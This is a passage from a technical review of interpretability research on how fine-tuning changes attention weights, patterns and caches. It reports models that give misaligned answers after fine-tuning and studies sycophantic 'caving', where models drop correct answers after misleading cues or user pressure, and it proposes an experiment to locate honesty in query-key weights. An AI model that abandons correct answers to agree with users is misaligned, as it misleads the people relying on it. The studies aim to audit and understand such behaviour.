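| All weights | 0.00003 | 97% |

Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at a learning rate about eight times higher. With stronger training, the models could answer in German without processing the prompt themselves. At most learning rates, their cache of the prompt still made the base model answer in German, so using the fine-tuned model either to process the prompt or to generate the answer was enough to produce the behaviour. At the highest rate for full fine-tuning, the cache made the base model answer in German in only 21% of cases, and most of the behaviour came from generating the answer with the fine-tuned model.

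Misalignment followed a different pattern. Fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models gave misaligned answers 5% to 8% of the time. When the base model used their cache for the prompt, at most 1% of its answers were misaligned. When the fine-tuned models used the base model's cache, their rate fell to at most 2%. Neither the fine-tuned cache nor the fine-tuned model was enough alone to reproduce the original rate. The finding that dispositions transfer with the cache therefore comes mainly from LoRA at a moderate learning rate, and an auditor should not assume that it holds for a fully fine-tuned model.

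When moving the cache transfers a disposition, the keys and V vectors move together, so either could be responsible. Loos and Eberle cite a study by Lin and colleagues (2026) on the safety of sharing caches between base and instruction-tuned models, in which reused V vectors mattered more than reused keys.

A similar result for dispositions would count against the claim about QK weights, but not conclusively. A V vector doesn't affect attention in its own layer, but it changes what a head writes at the answer's position. Later layers compute their queries from that output, so changing V vectors in an early layer can redirect attention in later ones. To separate this indirect effect from the V vectors' other effects, an experimenter would have to control the attention patterns directly.

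## Swapping attention patterns and head weights between training stages

An experimenter can control attention directly by running one checkpoint with the attention patterns that another checkpoint computed on the same prompt. Comparing attention maps from before and after fine-tuning is simpler, but it can show only that attention changed, not whether the change affected behaviour.

### Attention maps before and after tuning

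A user who tells a chatbot she dislikes jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans probably doesn't want a list of jazz clubs. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test from 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Mistral-7B on 80% of the topics, with answers the model had written after being reminded of the user's preference. On the remaining topics, the fine-tuned model followed preferences much better, even in conversations far longer than those it was trained on. It also attended up to 4.97% more to the preference text while writing its answers.

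Other training can reduce attention to text that a model should ignore. In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, such as a false rule that any answer except E scores zero. They used DPO and PPO to train Qwen3-8B to ignore or reject these options. The rate at which the extra option turned a correct answer into a wrong one fell from 18.3% to 15.4% with DPO and to 14.3% with PPO.

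Before this training, many heads in the later layers drew more from option E than from the average of the other four options. PPO and DPO both mostly reduced this difference. PPO reduced it fairly evenly across heads, while DPO left the remaining difference concentrated in fewer heads.

Neither team changed the attention directly to test whether the behaviour would change too. In the experiment with the extra option, the LoRA updates covered every attention and MLP projection, so the heads' inputs changed along with their weights. Liou and colleagues describe their measure as the norm of each option's contribution, so it probably depends on the V vectors as well as on attention.

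The answer a model is about to give can also affect its attention. Gupta and colleagues found that certain heads attend to an option's letter because the model is about to choose it. When the models answered wrongly without any misleading text, these heads attended most to the wrong letter on 22% to 47% of questions, compared with 4% of the questions that the models answered correctly. A model that learns to reject option E could therefore attend to it less because it is no longer about to answer E.

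### Cues, readers and writers

To find out whether attention causes a behaviour, Gupta and colleagues studied models that give up a correct answer after a misleading hint. They call the hint a cue. It points to a wrong option without offering any real evidence for it, and they used four main types:

- A suggested answer, in which the user says, for example, that she thinks the answer is B.
- A prior commitment, which falsely tells the model that it already chose the wrong option.
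- A distractor fact, which is true but irrelevant information about the wrong option.
- A wrong example, which shows the same question earlier in the prompt with the wrong answer marked as correct.

A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue and switches to the cued option with it. The team also measured susceptibility, which captures changes too small to alter the answer. If $X$ is the cued option, susceptibility is

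$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{prompt with cue}) - p(X \mid \text{prompt without cue})$$

If a cue raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.30 while the probability of the correct answer stays at 0.55, the model has a susceptibility of 0.20 but has not caved (these numbers are invented). Aligned models caved on 4% to 98% of the questions they could otherwise answer, depending on the model and the type of cue.

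To find the heads responsible, the team ran the model on the prompt with the cue, replaced each head's output at the last token with its output from the prompt without the cue, and checked whether the correct answer returned. Replacing the outputs of eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Replacing those of eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, replacing eight heads' outputs reversed only 44%, so the effect was spread across more heads.

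The team sorted the heads into readers, which attend most often to the letter of the cued option, and writers, which strongly affect the answer but usually attend most to other tokens. If the names are accurate, readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers, but the researchers tested that route only in Gemma-2-2b. Resetting three readers in that model reversed 17 of 76 switched answers, but only 1 when the writers' outputs were held fixed. Resetting three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, but only 3 with the writers' outputs fixed. The writers therefore pass on the effects of many heads, not only readers.

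### Base models already follow cues

Most base models can barely handle chat prompts, so a comparison in chat format can make it look as if fine-tuning created the caving. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested the models on plain text, which both the base and fine-tuned versions can handle. The table shows the share of answers that switched, among questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

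| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, aligned | Chat, base | Chat, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

Fine-tuning seems to make Gemma and Llama cave much more in chat format, but it makes them cave less in plain text. OLMo caved more in plain text after fine-tuning, though the increase was not statistically significant when scoring used the text the model wrote instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

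If the base model already caves, fine-tuning cannot have introduced caving. But fine-tuning could still have changed when the model caves and how easily, and the QK weights could store either change.

### Copying old weights into a tuned model

Gupta and colleagues tested this by replacing tuned models' query and output weights with the base model's in three reader heads, three writer heads, or all six. If fine-tuning had used those weights to store the tendency to cave, restoring the base weights should have changed how often the model caved. For this test, they used a fixed list of questions and measured caving as the share of all prompts with a cue that the model answered with the cued option.

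In Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after it. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2b, it was 100% before and 95% to 99% after. Gemma started at 100% because the team chose questions on which it had already given in. Copying a whole attention layer made just as little difference, as did copying the heads' key-value groups in Tulu.

The six heads still contribute when the model gives in, since resetting their outputs reverses many switched answers. But their query and output weights don't need to be new for this to happen. This is evidence against both new encoding and re-weighting in the heads' query weights.

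Copying only the query weights does not restore the whole QK product. Copying a full attention layer does, but the team copied only one layer at a time. Many small changes spread over the QK weights of other layers could go undetected in all of these tests.

A null result also needs a positive control to show that copying weights can change this behaviour at all. For this control, the team copied early-layer weights in the other direction, from the SFT checkpoint into the Llama base model, and tested the result in chat format.

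| Llama base model with | Caving | Correct answers without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| No new weights | 21% | 3% |
| New MLPs in layers 0 and 1 | 57% | 22% |
| All new weights in layers 0 to 11 | 90% | 72% |
| All new weights (the SFT checkpoint) | 80% | 74% |

In the control, the readers and writers in Llama kept all their old weights in both partial copies because they are in layers 15 to 20. With only the first 12 layers replaced, these old heads produced at least as much caving as the full SFT checkpoint. Replacing only two MLPs closed about 61% of the gap in caving, even though every QK weight in that model came from the base model.

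Much of this change is probably the model learning to handle the chat format. The unmodified base model answered only 3% of the questions correctly without a cue, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. The larger copy also includes the QK weights of layers 0 to 11, and the experiment does not show whether they contributed.

The team also copied the readers' and writers' weights from the aligned models into the base models. The result is weak evidence, again because the base models answered only 3% and 17% of the questions correctly in chat format.

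### Making a base model cave in chat format

It takes little training to make the Llama base model cave in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues, while the Tulu SFT stage used 939,000 examples. Gupta and colleagues also tried changing only the prompt or the activations.

| Change to the Llama base model | Caving | For comparison |
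|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 200 general examples | 86–94% | 80% after full SFT |
| Fine-tuning on 200 code examples | 81–91% | 80% after full SFT |
| Eight general dialogue turns before the question | 69% | 22% without them |
| One direction added to the residual stream | 87% | 78% after full SFT, 18% with a random direction |

The 200 general examples seem to have activated heads that were already there. Resetting the eight heads that mattered most in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the switched answers in these models, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%. In the models tuned on code, resetting the same eight reversed 37% to 58%. Training that has nothing to do with flattery or agreement can therefore make a model sycophantic in chat format, as a side effect of teaching it to act as an assistant.

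The fine-tuning runs don't show which weights were responsible, because the LoRA updates covered every attention and MLP projection. The experiments in the last two rows of the table are more useful here because they don't change any weights.

The direction in the last row is the SFT checkpoint's average activation minus the base model's, on prompts without cues, at layer 12 and the last token. Adding it to the base model's residual stream changes the later heads' inputs but not their QK weights. This made the base model cave as often as the SFT checkpoint, as the changed-inputs account predicts. The result does not prove that SFT works this way, since new QK weights in the first 12 layers could have helped produce the direction.

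The caving figures in this table include questions that the model would have answered wrongly anyway. Without a cue, the base model with the added direction answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the SFT checkpoint, so adding the direction does not fully reproduce the tuned model. Of the 120 test items, 45 shared a question with an item used to compute the direction.

The format of the eight dialogue turns mattered more than their content. The team wrote the same text as question-and-answer pairs without the user and assistant markers, and tested both versions on 383 prompts chosen without looking at any model's answers. Susceptibility was 0.14 with the markers, 0.04 without them, and 0.06 when nothing came before the question. On 41 items that the model could answer correctly with either version, it abandoned the correct answer on 46% with the markers and on none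 without them. In a similar test, Gemma-2-2b did so on 17% with the markers and on none without them.

This resembles the way some fine-tuned behaviours attach to the tokens of the chat template. However, the team could not establish that the markers alone are enough. They tested this with dialogues in which a user states a false fact, but the base model almost never gave either the correct or the cued answer afterwards.

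### Swapping attention patterns between DPO and RL

The weight-copying experiments compare a base model with its first tuned version. Gupta and colleagues used a different method for the last stage of training, when reinforcement learning turns the DPO checkpoint into the final model. They ran 13 comparisons across five pairs of checkpoints with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Susceptibility rose in 12 of them, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

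The increases were small. On one set of cues, susceptibility rose by 0.075 in Tulu-3-8B and by 0.074 in OLMo-2-7B. It did not rise in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu, but reinforcement learning had changed that model's weights by only about 0.0016% of their norm. The reported change for the 8-billion-parameter version was 45 times as large but still only about 0.07%, so a very small change to the weights was enough to alter the behaviour measurably.

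For the pattern swap, the team ran both checkpoints on the same prompt, then reran one with the other's attention patterns in every head of six layers. The receiving checkpoint kept its own V vectors and output weights. The swap covered the six layers directly below the lowest reader, which are layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo.

Let $S$ be susceptibility. When the DPO checkpoint receives the RL checkpoint's patterns, the share of the difference that moves is

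$$M = \frac{S(\text{DPO with RL patterns}) - S(\text{DPO})}{S(\text{RL}) - S(\text{DPO})}$$

If the DPO checkpoint had a susceptibility of 0.20, the RL checkpoint 0.26 and the modified one 0.24, $M$ would be 0.67 (again with invented numbers). A similar formula covers the opposite swap, which should make the RL checkpoint less susceptible.

The team also swapped the Q, K and V vectors separately. The table gives $M$ for suggested-answer cues in each direction of the swap.

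| Taken from the other checkpoint | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 0.72 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| Queries only | 0.50 and 0.46 | 0.57 and 0.54 |
| Keys only | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.22 and 0.24 |
| V vectors only | 0.38 and 0.33 | 0.21 and 0.28 |

Swapping the patterns moved 61% to 73% of the difference, and the models still answered correctly without a cue. In OLMo, queries alone moved almost as much as the full patterns. In Tulu, queries had a larger effect than keys or V vectors, but all three contributed. The effects overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total.

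The swap also worked for two types of cue that the team had held back. Three of the four combinations of model and cue type showed a measurable difference between the checkpoints, and in those three the swap moved 48% to 78% of the difference.

Most of the difference in these tests therefore depends on where the middle layers attend. If reinforcement learning had acted only through V vectors, output weights or MLPs without redirecting attention, swapping the patterns would have had little effect. But $M$ is a share of a small difference, and the main test used only 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo. With the benchmark's original suggested-answer prompts, Tulu's susceptibility rose by only 0.009, indistinguishable from zero. The difference that the swap explains is clearer with the team's own set of milder cues.

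### A failed rule and a second set of controls

Swapping attention patterns in any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its answers. Gupta and colleagues therefore required in advance that swapping the chosen layers move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping any control set without middle or reader layers.

The chosen layers failed this rule in Tulu. Two random sets of layers moved between 0.63 and 0.74 of the difference, about as much as the six middle layers did. Both random sets included layer 17, which holds Tulu's main writer. Ten other sets, which contained none of the middle, reader or writer layers, moved between −0.29 and 0.14 of the difference.

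The team then drew 20 new random sets of six layers for each model, this time leaving out the writer's layer as well. Testing each set in both directions gave 80 results across the two models, all between −0.3 and 0.3. So the effect doesn't come from disturbing just any six layers. But the second set of controls leaves out a layer that the first set had shown to be effective, so it can show that the difference depends on this region of the network, but not that the six middle layers are special within it.

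Swapping layer 17 alone in Tulu moved 0.68 and 0.64 of the difference. Swapping it together with the middle layers moved 0.88 and 0.89, far less than the sum of the two separate effects. The middle layers may act partly by changing what the writer in layer 17 attends to. The researchers noticed layer 17's role in the same questions they used to measure it, so this result needs to be tested on new questions.

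The readers, the heads that attend most to the cue, were less important than their name suggests. In OLMo, swapping the attention patterns of the three reader layers moved about half the difference in susceptibility. In Tulu, the same swap moved susceptibility in the wrong direction, with $M$ below −0.25. An auditor who watched only the readers would have missed the layers that mattered in Tulu.

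The swaps were part of a larger set of tests with rules written beforehand, and Gupta and colleagues list 13 rules that their results did not meet. They kept the rules in their own log, which has no external timestamps, so outsiders cannot verify when the team wrote each one.

### Turning attention up and down by hand

If fine-tuning works by re-weighting, an experimenter should be able to reproduce its effect by strengthening or weakening attention in the original model. Gupta and colleagues did this by adding $\log \lambda$ to the attention score of every token in the cue. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so this multiplies the cue's weight by $\lambda$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If a cue receives 10% of a head's attention, $\lambda = 2$ raises its share to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.9)$, or about 18%.

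In the Llama base model, the team changed attention to the cue only in the middle layers. Susceptibility was 0.05 when they removed this attention, 0.18 at its normal level and 0.23 when they multiplied it by four. In the OLMo base model, susceptibility was 0.02 with the attention removed, 0.32 at the normal level, 0.34 at double and 0.32 at four times. The middle layers therefore already carried the cue's effect before fine-tuning, and stronger attention could increase it.

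The method also works between the DPO and RL checkpoints. The researchers chose $\lambda$ so that the reader heads in one checkpoint attended to the cued letter as often as those in the other, without looking at the answers. Scaling attention only in the middle layers closed 75% to 99% of the difference in susceptibility. Scaling it only at the reader heads closed less than half of the difference in OLMo and none in Tulu. The controls are weak because scaling attention in other layers could close at most 43% of the gap in the reader heads' attention.

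The team also tested whether the change in the queries depends on the prompt. For each middle layer, they averaged the difference between the DPO and RL queries at the last token and added the resulting fixed vector $c$ to the receiving checkpoint's queries. Adding $c$ changes the attention pattern only if the keys already differ along $c$.

In Tulu, the fixed vectors moved 0.51 and 0.50 of the difference, as much as swapping the actual queries did. The receiving checkpoint's own keys must therefore already distinguish the relevant tokens. This fits re-weighting better than a new distinction in the key weights. In OLMo, the fixed vectors moved only 0.23 and 0.24, so more of the change seems to depend on the prompt.

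### How both results can be true

Copying old query weights hardly changed how often models gave in, but swapping queries transferred much of the difference in susceptibility. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so these results do not conflict.

| | Weight copy | Pattern swap |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Base and first tuned model | DPO and RL |
| Location | Three readers and three writers, or one layer | Six middle layers |
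| What the experimenter moves | Mostly query and output weights | Attention patterns or vectors computed on the prompt |
| Measure | Share of prompts answered with the cued option | Probability of the cued option |
| Result | Almost no change | 61–73% of the difference moves |

The most important difference between swap experiments is what the experimenter swaps. The RL checkpoint's queries depend on both its query weights and its residual stream, which earlier layers have already changed, so swapping them transfers both the weight term and the input term of the attention score.

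Reinforcement learning could have changed $W_Q$ or $W_K$ in the middle layers, or changed an early MLP so that the old QK weights receive a stronger signal from the cue. Either change would produce the same result in the pattern swap.

The change in attention causes much of the change in behaviour, but it could come from the QK weights of the middle layers or from somewhere else in the network. Copying those weights between the DPO and RL checkpoints would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Gupta and colleagues did not do this. Their conclusion that post-training changes when and how strongly a model uses an existing mechanism is compatible with both.

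### Does caving measure a value?

Even a clear answer about the QK weights would apply only to caving, which is a doubtful substitute for a value, partly because it was tested with multiple-choice questions. Some heads in language models specialise in choosing answer letters, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they identified may overlap with these. If so, they may have found a mechanism for picking a letter rather than one for agreeing with people.

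Their results on trivia questions without answer options make this a serious possibility. In each question, the user states a wrong belief. Resetting the same heads reversed 15.6% of the switched answers in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 4 of 56 switched answers, compared with 3 for the best random set. Resetting only Llama's writers reversed 10.

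The heads had a larger effect in conversations where the user challenges the model's correct first answer. Resetting the readers and writers made Gemma keep its correct answer in 75% of the cases where it would otherwise have withdrawn it. The figure for Llama was 44%, all due to the writers. The heads therefore have some role outside multiple choice, but they explain only a small part of sycophancy in free text.

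The models also follow cues that carry no social pressure, such as an irrelevant fact about one option. When a user named an option but claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, Gemma-2-2b still chose that option on 71% of questions, compared with 14% when there was no cue. This looks more like a tendency to pick whichever option the prompt mentions than like sycophancy.

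Attention to the cue also doesn't depend on whether the cue is true. When the team reduced Gemma's attention to cues to a tenth, they removed 75% of the caving that wrong cues had added and 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added. An honest model should resist a false suggestion and accept a true one, so how strongly a model attends to cues is a poor measure of its honesty.

Models also cave much less often when they can work out the answer by reasoning. Tulu-3-8B caved on 84% of arithmetic questions when it answered immediately, but on 10% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, reasoning lowered the rate only from 92% to 64%. Caving meets some of the tests for a value commitment, since it occurs with several kinds of cue and clearly affects the model's choices. But its rate depends so much on format and on the opportunity to reason that it is little evidence of a stable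 priority.

The training recipe also affects susceptibility. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and the final Tulu model start from the same base model, but Meta's version was less susceptible by 0.15 to 0.16. Even if the heads come from pretraining, post-training can considerably change how much they affect the answer.

### Other studies of sycophancy and persuasion heads

Other researchers have found some of the same heads in different experiments. Gupta and colleagues compare their results with *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which identifies heads that determine whether a model gives in to persuasion. In OLMo-2-7B, the main persuasion head is also the strongest head for following cues. In Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, the main persuasion head is in the same position as Llama 3.1's main writer head. Llama has 1,024 heads, so this match is unlikely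 to be a coincidence.

Sun and colleagues also report that a band of earlier layers builds the feature that the persuasion heads use. Similarly, in the Tulu results, changing attention in the middle layers had much more effect than changing it at the readers. In both cases, the heads that affect the final choice depend on what earlier layers compute.

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Sixing Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. According to Gupta and colleagues' description, the same heads carry a user's stated opinion in both versions, and post-training strengthens them. This is consistent with re-weighting but does not show that the QK weights changed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) locates sycophancy in heads that detect errors. These heads are present in a base model and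 remain in later aligned releases.

According to Gupta and colleagues, all three studies use either released checkpoints or pairs of models from before and after one step of training. The studies add evidence that the heads come from pretraining, but they cannot show which later stage changed those heads' effect. The work on stated opinions also suggests that sycophancy has more than one mechanism. In the instruction-tuned Llama, challenging an answer without giving a reason engages partly different heads than stating an opinion does. An auditor who checked only the heads for one kind of pressure could miss a change in how the model responds to the other.

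## Designing an experiment that isolates the query and key weights

Nobody appears to have copied the query and key (QK) weights of every layer from one checkpoint into another and then measured a value. The tools exist, but it is hard to find a measure that captures a value and to tell when mixing two models has produced a broken one.

### A value and the situations that test it

Honesty is a reasonable value to test if the prompt gives the model a reason to be dishonest. Suppose a user shares a business plan that contains an arithmetic error, mentions that investors have already seen it, and asks for encouragement. An answer counts as honest only if it points out the error, so a refusal doesn't count.

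The training examples could cover recipes and school essays, with honest responses preferred to flattering ones. The test would then cover finance, medicine and travel, in several formats and languages, to check whether the value generalizes. The conflict between honesty and the user's wishes tests whether the value affects the model's choices. A second message, in which the user objects or claims expertise, tests whether the value is stable. Half of the users' plans in the test should contain no error, because otherwise a model that finds fault with everything would look honest.

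If the fine-tuned model doesn't improve on all three tests, the experiment should stop there, since there is no value commitment to locate.

### Checkpoints and training runs

The experiment should start from a public SFT checkpoint, such as one from the Olmo 3 or Tülu 3 family. A base model is a poor choice because it may be unable to hold a conversation. One Llama base model answered only 3% of questions correctly in chat format. Public training data also lets the experimenter search for test situations that the model has already seen. However, an experiment that starts from an SFT checkpoint can only show what the new training stored, not what SFT had already stored.

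The experimenter trains all weights from that checkpoint with DPO on the honesty pairs, using perhaps five random seeds. Five placebo runs use the same number of pairs but train a preference unrelated to honesty, such as one for shorter paragraphs. They show how much any fine-tuning of this size changes the results. More prompts would make the estimate for one trained model more precise, but testing whether another run would put the value in the same place requires more seeds.

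### Building the hybrid models

A hybrid takes each of three groups of weights from either the starting checkpoint or the tuned one:

- the QK weights of every head in every layer
- the OV weights of every head in every layer
- all other weights, mainly the MLPs and embeddings.

Three groups with two versions each give eight models, including the two originals. Every hybrid takes its new weights from a single training run.

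The experiment has to transfer the query and key matrices together, because only their product affects the scores. If one model has $2W_Q$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}W_K$ and the other has $W_Q$ and $W_K$, a hybrid with the first model's query matrix and the second's key matrix would double every score. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a related task, combining several fine-tuned models into one.

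The experiment also has to assign smaller parameters to a group. Query and key biases belong with the QK weights, as do the learned scales that some models apply to queries and keys. Many models also multiply the residual stream by a learned scale just before attention, which affects queries, keys and V vectors. Multiplying that scale into the query, key and V matrices beforehand lets each group have its own version.

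Two checks catch programming errors. Copying a checkpoint's own weights into itself should change nothing, and copying all three groups should reproduce the tuned model. When Gupta and colleagues ran a similar check on their attention swaps, a checkpoint given its own patterns reproduced its original logits to four decimal places.

### An invented example

Suppose the hybrids point out the error in the following shares of flawed plans. The numbers are invented, and for now the OV weights count as part of everything else.

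| | Everything else old | Everything else new |
|---|---|---|
| QK weights old | 5% | 50% |
| QK weights new | 8% | 65% |

Fine-tuning raised honesty by 60 percentage points, from 5% to 65%. The new QK weights add 3 points if the experimenter inserts them first and 15 if they go in last, an average of 9. Everything else adds 45 points if it goes in first and 57 if it goes in last, an average of 51. Game theorists call such an average over all orders a Shapley value. Shapley values are convenient because they add up to the total, which here is 60 points.

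The interaction is $65 - 50 - 8 + 5 = 12$ points, which neither change produces alone. Perhaps the new MLPs mark an arithmetic error more clearly, and the new QK weights make later heads attend to that mark. Averaging assigns 6 of these points to each change, but this split is only a convention. The new QK weights don't add exactly 9 points in any model, so a report should give the individual effects of 3 and 15 points alongside the 9-point average.

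A negative interaction would mean that the new QK weights and the other new weights are partly redundant. If the QK weights alone gave 40%, the other weights alone gave 50%, and both together gave 55%, then adding the QK weights first would gain 35 points over the 5% baseline, while adding them last would gain only 5.

The interaction also depends on the scale. Percentages bunch up near zero, so a push that moves a model from 50% to 65% may move it only from 5% to 8%. Log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, remove much of this effect:

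| QK weights inserted | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.50 |
| Last | 15 | 0.62 |
| Average share of the total | 15% | 16% |

On this scale the interaction nearly disappears, while the average share hardly changes. So the 12 points may not come from the weights working together. The new QK weights might shift both models by about the same amount, with a more visible effect where the model's probabilities were already close to even.

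Separating the OV weights from the rest requires all eight models. Suppose the other four rates are 10% with only the OV weights new, 30% with only the remaining weights new, 16% with the QK and OV weights new, and 37% with the QK and remaining weights new. The average contribution over the six orders of adding the three groups is 8.2 points for the QK weights, 15.7 for the OV weights and 36.2 for the rest. The QK share has dropped from 9 to 8.2, although no QK weight has changed. The average depends on how the experimenter divides up the other weights, so the experimenter has to fix that division in advance.

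### Decision rules

For storage, the first and last insertions matter more than their average, because they correspond to the separate conditions of producing the behaviour and removing it. Gupta and colleagues treated a transfer of at least 60% of a difference as substantial and a transfer below 30% as none. With those thresholds, the rules could be:

- The QK weights store the value if both insertions account for at least 60% of the total in at least four of the five seeds.
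- They don't store it if both account for less than 30% in at least four seeds.
- Any other result counts as a joint or unclear effect.

In the invented example, the shares are 5% and 25%. If the other seeds gave similar results, the QK weights would contribute to honesty but not store it. The experimenter should publicly register such rules, the scale, the test prompts and the checks on general ability before building any hybrid.

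A positive result would still leave open whether the QK weights encode something new or strengthen attention patterns the model already had. To test this, experimenters could put the old QK weights into the tuned model and multiply each head's attention scores by one number. They would choose this number to match the tuned model's attention, without looking at the answers. If this raised honesty from 50% to about 65%, rescaling the old scores would be enough to explain the QK effect. If it didn't, it would be more plausible that the tuned QK weights encode something new.

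If the result is negative, the useful follow-up is to run the 50% hybrid with the starting checkpoint's attention patterns. This would help separate changed inputs from a change elsewhere.

### How many prompts

To tell a rate $p_1$ from a rate $p_2$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

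independent prompts. For 50% and 60%, this is $7.85 \times 0.49 / 0.01$, or about 385 per condition. Power of 80% means that the experiment would miss a real difference of this size one time in five. The same method gives the numbers for the invented example:

| Comparison | Difference | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 385 |
| QK weights inserted last (50% and 65%) | 15 points | 167 |
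| QK weights inserted first (5% and 8%) | 3 points | 1,057 |
| Interaction, using all four models | 12 points | 327 |

These figures assume that each model receives different prompts. Giving every hybrid the same prompts usually takes fewer prompts, because the comparison between two models then depends only on the prompts where their results differ. If the result changes in one direction on 15% of prompts and in the other direction on 5%, about 155 prompts are enough to detect the 10-point difference.

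Repeated answers to the same prompts are a poor substitute for new prompts, as in the test of misalignment heads, which used only nine prompts. With 16 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the experimenter needs $1 + 15 \times 0.5 = 8.5$ times as many answers as if all the answers were independent. This raises the number required from 385 to about 3,270, spread over 205 prompts. Prompts can also be duplicates by accident. Gupta and colleagues found that in 24% of their suggested-answer items, the versions with and without the hint were identical after preprocessing, and they excluded those items from their caving rates.

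### When a hybrid breaks

A hybrid can fail because its parts never trained together. Maurya and colleagues point out that changing early layers gives later layers activations that neither original model would have produced. When a hybrid fails this way, its honesty declines along with the rest of its performance.

Each hybrid therefore needs a test of general knowledge, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, and a rating of coherence. It also needs prompts similar to the target ones, such as requests to summarise the same business plans, since broad tests can miss damage confined to such prompts. *PatchBench* (2026) tests interventions on activations in both ways, with variations on each targeted prompt and with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If a hybrid does much worse than both of its parents, its honesty score is weak evidence of where honesty is stored. Dropping only the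 incoherent answers wouldn't fix this, because the remaining prompts might be the easy ones.

Maurya and colleagues reduce such damage by fitting each component to the activations it will receive in the merged model. That makes sense for building a useful model, but it would spoil this test because the adjusted weights would no longer be the ones fine-tuning produced, and the adjustment itself could create or remove the behaviour.

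### When other components compensate

Backup heads and other components could also hide the effect of restoring old QK weights by compensating for it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this kind of compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as the difference between the resulting change in the correct token's logit and what the head itself adds to that logit.

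Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the effect lost by removing the head. They estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. A model rescales the residual stream before computing its logits, and removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. They recommend either not replacing the output with zeros, which changes the size of the stream most, or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

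When attention heads are removed from a model, other heads can compensate and hide most of the removed heads' contribution. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small uses three main heads to produce "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

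Gong and colleagues find backup heads by removing the main heads and measuring how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining head. Their method ranked a known backup above an unrelated head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But it requires a known set of main heads, and nobody has such a set for honesty.

The cause of self-repair is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup switches on. They weakened the signal from one or two neurons by degrees while four chat models judged statements true or false. Other components' contributions changed roughly in a straight line:

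$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal and $E_r$ is what component $r$ contributes to the judgement. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the component always opposes the signal, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. Of 81 directions tested, 68 had reliable slopes and 52 of those were negative.

In these tests, renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below the earlier estimate of 30%. The two figures come from different interventions, and removing a whole head may change the residual stream's size more than altering one neuron does. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the share of negative slopes could be quite different for other directions.

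A model can compensate for a weight swap, even though a swap removes nothing outright. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports compensation in GPT-2 XL even when the heads' weights were only rounded coarsely. Fine-tuning may also change how much a model compensates. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which self-repair for one head grew during fine-tuning on the task of naming the right person. Restoring old weights in the tuned model could then look less effective than copying new ones into the starting model, for reasons unrelated to storage.

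Two sets of weights compensate for each other when swapping either one alone has little effect but swapping both has a much larger one. The experimenter can also test for this by holding the outputs of later heads at their values from the unmodified tuned model, so that those heads can't respond to the swap. A bigger effect with those outputs fixed would point to compensation. Blending the attention scores from the old and new QK weights in steps would show whether the response is gradual, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict.

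### Shared keys and position encoding

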